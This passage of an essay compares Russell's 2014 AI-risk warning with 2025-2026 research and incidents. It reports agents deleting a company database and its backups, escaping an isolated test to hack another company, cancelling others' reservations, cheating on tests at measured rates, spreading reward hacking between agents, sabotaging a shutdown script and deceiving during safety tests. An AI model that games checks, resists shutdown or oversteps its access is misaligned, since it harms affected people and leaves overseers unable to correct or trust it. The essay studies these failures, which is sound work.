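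A robot can even be temporarily impossible to correct when its code has no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to place a block at the side, while for the other shape, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. Suppose the robot assigns the right shape a probability of 0.3 and sees the person place a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would do this half the time, so the probability rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The robot finishes the wrong shape, and no other move by the person would have stopped it.

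The robot can fix this by treating the person as a teacher. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown this by placing the block on top, so placing it at the side must mean they want this one. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in games where actions can distinguish the goals this way, the robot learns the goal in one step. Their result holds only if the goal is one the robot has considered, so it doesn't answer Carey or Yudkowsky.

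### Whose preferences?

Many readers asked Russell whose values he planned to put into the machine. When Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, raised a version of this question, Russell sent a reply, which Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values, and he quoted *Human Compatible*, which calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid. By "value" he had meant utility, which covers anything "from pizza to paradise", so the book uses "preferences" instead. A machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of models if necessary, and treat them all as uncertain.

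This answers the fear that Russell would impose his own morality on everyone, but it doesn't settle what a machine should do when people disagree. Russell gave the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If its action affected only people in China, their preferences would decide, but if it also affected Americans, trade-offs would be necessary. He added that this is true whoever makes the choice, whether a machine, the United Nations or God.

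Adding up people's utilities requires a common scale, which their behaviour does not supply. Suppose loud music is worth +3 in the model of Ann's preferences and −5 in the model of Ben's. The sum is −2, so the machine keeps the music off. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would not change any prediction about what she chooses for herself, but the sum would become +25 and the music would go on. Somebody has to make a moral decision about how Ann's scale compares with Ben's. Russell is right that governments face the same difficulty. He also pointed out that a machine could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe, because whether humans should survive is not one of those dilemmas.

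Russell was more worried about people whose own preferences are inconsistent. He told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it may be very hard to work out the preferences behind it, and that preferences change over a lifetime or with a mood. A machine might also change them on purpose, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. He suggested that machines learn people's "meta-preferences" about which kinds of change are acceptable. The 2016 model cannot represent changing preferences, because it defines θ as fixed. It also assumes that θ gives every outcome a number, whereas *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, as Eckersley did, for allowing some options to be unranked.

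### What "provably" came to mean

Russell did not say in 2014 what theorem would make a machine "provably aligned". In the 2015 slides he proposed "provably beneficial" AI, put an asterisk beside both words, and wrote underneath, "Yes, but how?" He also mentioned theorems on "probably approximately aligned learning". The name echoes a standard theory of machine learning, which shows that a learner with enough examples will probably make few errors, a much weaker guarantee than certainty.

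The theorems that followed are conditional. If a person behaves in a certain way, and the machine starts with a suitable prior and plans well enough, then the machine will defer, or learn, or do nearly as well as possible. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, with a guarantee of approaching at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best achievable result. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But the guarantee applies to a person who also follows the prescribed method. Nobody has proved that a particular machine will benefit the people who use it, which is what most readers in 2014 would have taken "provably" to mean.

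Even without proofs, assistance games are hard to solve, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found an exact method that was exponentially faster than the original and didn't require the person to be perfectly rational. But researchers still worked with at most about ten possible goals, in small grid worlds where the person wanted things like lemons or gemstones.

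In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, moved to a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. The team instead trained a neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next moves, and used the predictions to search ahead. In simulation, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

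The project was meant to solve Russell's original problem, but it produced a small example of it. While trying to get the standard algorithm to work, the team also rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an assistant that uses a language model to guess what the user might mean. It estimates how much better it would do if it knew the answer to a question, and asks only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth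 as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted without asking first.

A language model simulated the users in these tests. Exact planning was still infeasible, so the assistant weighs only a small set of guesses about what the user wants, far fewer than the "every logically possible preference" of *Human Compatible*. If the right guess is not among them, the assistant has to generate it later in the conversation.

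## How does the warning compare with the AI of 2025 and 2026?

In 2014 Russell wrote about machines that did not yet exist. Companies now sell AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, often with access to a customer's email, code and money. Researchers have measured how often these agents finish a task in a way nobody wanted. Their results support Russell's claim that a capable machine can do harm without malice, but fit less well with his assumption that a designer would write down the machine's objective.

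### Brooks's centuries

Brooks said in 2014 that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years. He has since kept a public record of his forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his dated 2018 predictions about cars, robots and space travel had held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He answered "No and yes" to his own question about whether he had seen language models coming. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on an already published paper, but he had no idea it would be language models.

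That paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, appeared in June 2017, less than three years after Brooks wrote of centuries. ChatGPT followed about five and a half years later, coincidentally the same gap as between Szilard's idea and his demonstration of it.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks still thinks machines lack what matters. He expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none before 2050 that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. He may be right about both, but AI systems have already caused harm without these abilities. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, describes three cases from that year. In April, an agent doing a routine job for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI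 model that had been given a hacking test in an isolated environment got out onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. An August report described an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

None of these agents needed to wish anyone ill. Brooks's forecast was about malevolence, which Russell had never said was necessary.

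### Who writes the objective?

Russell assumed that a human designer would supply the utility function. Nobody does this for a language model, whose training usually has three stages.

The model first learns to predict text that people have written. For each word, it receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct next word. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over an enormous amount of text.

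People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If the scores of answers A and B are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores. Finally, they train it on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests, and reinforce whatever behaviour earned high marks.

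Each training stage has an objective, but none of these objectives is a list of what people value. Models learn most of that from the text and the human judgements. The best argument that language models have weakened the warning rests on this. Barnett (2023) made it against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. MIRI's staff had often said that it would be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the sorcerer's apprentice, as Russell had, and blamed the flood on an objective that "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about." Barnett replied that anyone could now ask GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whether an outcome was good and would usually get a sensible answer. He did not expect models in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

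MIRI usually answers that it never doubted a machine could understand human values, and that the hard part was always getting one to care about them. Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might not care. But he distinguished a machine that privately understands what people value from one that will tell them, on request, how good an outcome is. The second supplies the function that MIRI had said was hard to write, which a designer could in principle give another machine as its objective.

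A critic in the discussion objected that such a function would still be a proxy. GPT-4 might judge ordinary outcomes about as well as a person, and still give a high score to some strange outcome that people would hate. A machine that searches hard for high scores is likely to find that outcome. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. That seems fair for a machine that gives advice, but less so for one that optimises against the judge, because people can also be fooled by somebody who tries hard enough.

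Barnett's argument weakens Russell's remark that human values are "very difficult to pin down". It does less to weaken his warning about variables the objective leaves out, because the last stage of training makes little use of what the model knows about people. For example, a test program gives full marks to any code that passes the tests, regardless of how it passes them.

Russell has been uneasy about the first stage. In talks since 2023 he has argued that people write to get things, such as agreement, money or affection, so a system that imitates their writing well may pick up some of their goals. He added that nobody knows whether this has happened. Adopting people's goals in this way would be the mistake his colleagues warned against with their coffee example in 2016.

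### You get what the test asks for

Reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without serving its purpose, is the modern form of Russell's genie. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

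In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a file store that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The objective included freeing space but not protecting the other team's work, which makes the case similar to the cauldron that Barnett expected models to fill safely.

The rates vary greatly. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

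| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Such a wide range of rates suggests that cheating depends a good deal on how a company trains its models, and that developers can reduce it. Pinker would have expected this. But even at the lowest rate, a model would cheat in eight of every thousand runs of this kind.

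Schneier and Raghavan blame such failures on unstated caveats that people understand but machines do not. One reader of their essay suggested telling the machine not to do anything a reasonable person wouldn't want. Kouremetis (2026) tried something similar in *Every Model Cheats*, giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. They passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. With the strictest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviours and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell to 8.5%.

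So spelling out the caveats helps a lot, as Schneier and Raghavan's explanation predicts. Their explanation doesn't account for the remaining 8.5%, where the model cheated despite the caveat in its instructions. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else do so, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Catching the cheat was a weak remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. A company that tests its agents one at a time would miss most of this cheating.

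The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. It points out that cheating also makes the results unreliable, because a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test.

### Wrong goal or plain error?

Russell described a machine that pursues the wrong objective competently. A machine might instead fail by blundering, which would call for different precautions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell the two apart by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

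average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when the runs are averaged, and variance is the scatter between them. If one player's darts always land 3 cm to the left and another's land 3 cm to the left or right at random, both have an average squared error of 9 cm², but the first player's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues called the share of error due to variance "incoherence". They found that incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and that in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a bad goal.

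This is good evidence against picturing today's models as single-minded maximisers, but purposeful behaviour can still count as incoherent under this measure. Suppose an agent cheats in one run out of five, with a cheat scored as 1 and an honest run as 0. The average squared error is 0.2, the bias squared is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.16. Variance makes up 80% of the error, so the cheating counts as 80% incoherent, even if the dishonest run followed a skilful plan throughout.

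Some of the cheating looks purposeful. When Kouremetis forbade web searches, the cheating shifted towards probing the computers that ran the test. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of other agents' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study of August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere.

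Everyday complaints are more mixed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping types. Overeagerness, or doing more than the user asked, appears in 43.4% of them and reward hacking in only 6.0%. About 79% describe negligible or minor damage and 3.4% describe severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so they don't show how common misbehaviour is. They suggest that misbehaving agents usually disturb neglected variables slightly, and only occasionally push them to the extremes that Russell described.

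### Switching the machine off

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested Russell's claim about self-preservation. It gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

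Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were confused. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers added that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when instructed not to.

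Training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks, and the shutdown script would have stopped it from finishing, so neither side needs to suppose that it feared for its existence. This is roughly what Russell meant by self-preservation for the sake of the assigned task. But Russell's machine would also resist a change of instructions, while o3 complied as soon as the instructions were clear. The experiment shows a model putting its task first when nobody has told it otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to correct it.

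### Harm through the internet

Russell thought a capable machine could affect the world through the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that InternetUA identifies as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models taking security tests broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions said that everything around them was simulated, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

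More troublingly, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that this time there was also a good deal of deception.

Kelly wrote in the Edge debate that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI responded at the time by citing the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than anyone could react. By 2026 there were many more examples, including the cases above, and Kelly's claim no longer held. His remedy, reprogramming, has held up better, since the developers could still retrain or withdraw all of these models. The harm was also local. Nothing so far comes close to the "irreversible impact on humanity" in Russell's comment, although the loss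 of a database and all its backups may be irreversible for the company affected.

### From no regulation to a prohibition

Russell's views on policy have changed more than his other views in the comment. In 2014 he did not want regulation of basic research. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He later signed the Statement on Superintelligence (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 130,000 people have signed it.

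Strictly speaking, Russell hasn't contradicted himself, because training an enormous model for sale is not basic research, and he has described the 2025 statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But in 2014 he expected researchers to change the goals of their field by themselves, and he evidently no longer does. In January 2025 he wrote in *Newsweek* that the race to build human-level AI was a race towards the edge of a cliff. In June 2026 he warned that humanity is losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

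According to an August 2026 profile in Air Mail, Russell still believes that a fairly straightforward change of technical approach would keep most of the benefits of AI and reduce the risk. He now seems to think the difficulty is that companies racing each other have little reason to make the change.

Whether alignment became "an intrinsic part" of AI work, as Russell hoped, depends on what counts as alignment. Training on human judgements counts, and all large developers use it. It helped turn a text predictor into an assistant that people would pay for. In that sense, the field took his advice for commercial reasons.

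Brooks predicts that over the next decade companies will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of it not yet invented. He noticed advertisements on San Francisco buses for a firm that sells such controls. This kind of containment is added afterwards by another company, whereas in Russell's comparison with fusion, the people who design the reactor also design the magnetic field.

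### Lanier's translators and drones

Lanier's complaint about unpaid contributors has aged well. Language models learn from the work of far more people than translation software did, and many writers, artists and publishers have sued over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the money compensated authors for piracy, not for their part in making the model. Lanier wanted contributors to be paid regularly, and the ruling gives companies little reason to do so.

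He also argued that such systems would always need fresh human examples. That is still true of news and slang, but less so of programming and mathematics, where a model can now improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Russell came to share Lanier's worry about weapons but favored a different remedy. In 2017 he worked with the Future of Life Institute on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that assassinate political opponents, and showed it at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons. The drones closely resemble those in Lanier's thought experiment. Russell campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Such a ban would not cover drones with human pilots, whereas Lanier wanted society to deal with the drones whoever or whatever was flying them.

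Lanier's reason was that the AI component would be "of little importance", and he added that no algorithm was yet good enough to fly such a drone. The war in Ukraine has undermined both claims. Jamming the radio link is one of the cheapest defences against a drone with a human pilot, and both sides have responded with software that steers the drone without a pilot through the last part of its flight. The actuator is the same with or without this software, but the algorithm determines whether jamming works. OpenAI's July incident similarly shows the weakness of trying to control machines by limiting what they can reach, since the model began the test in an isolated environment and found a way out.
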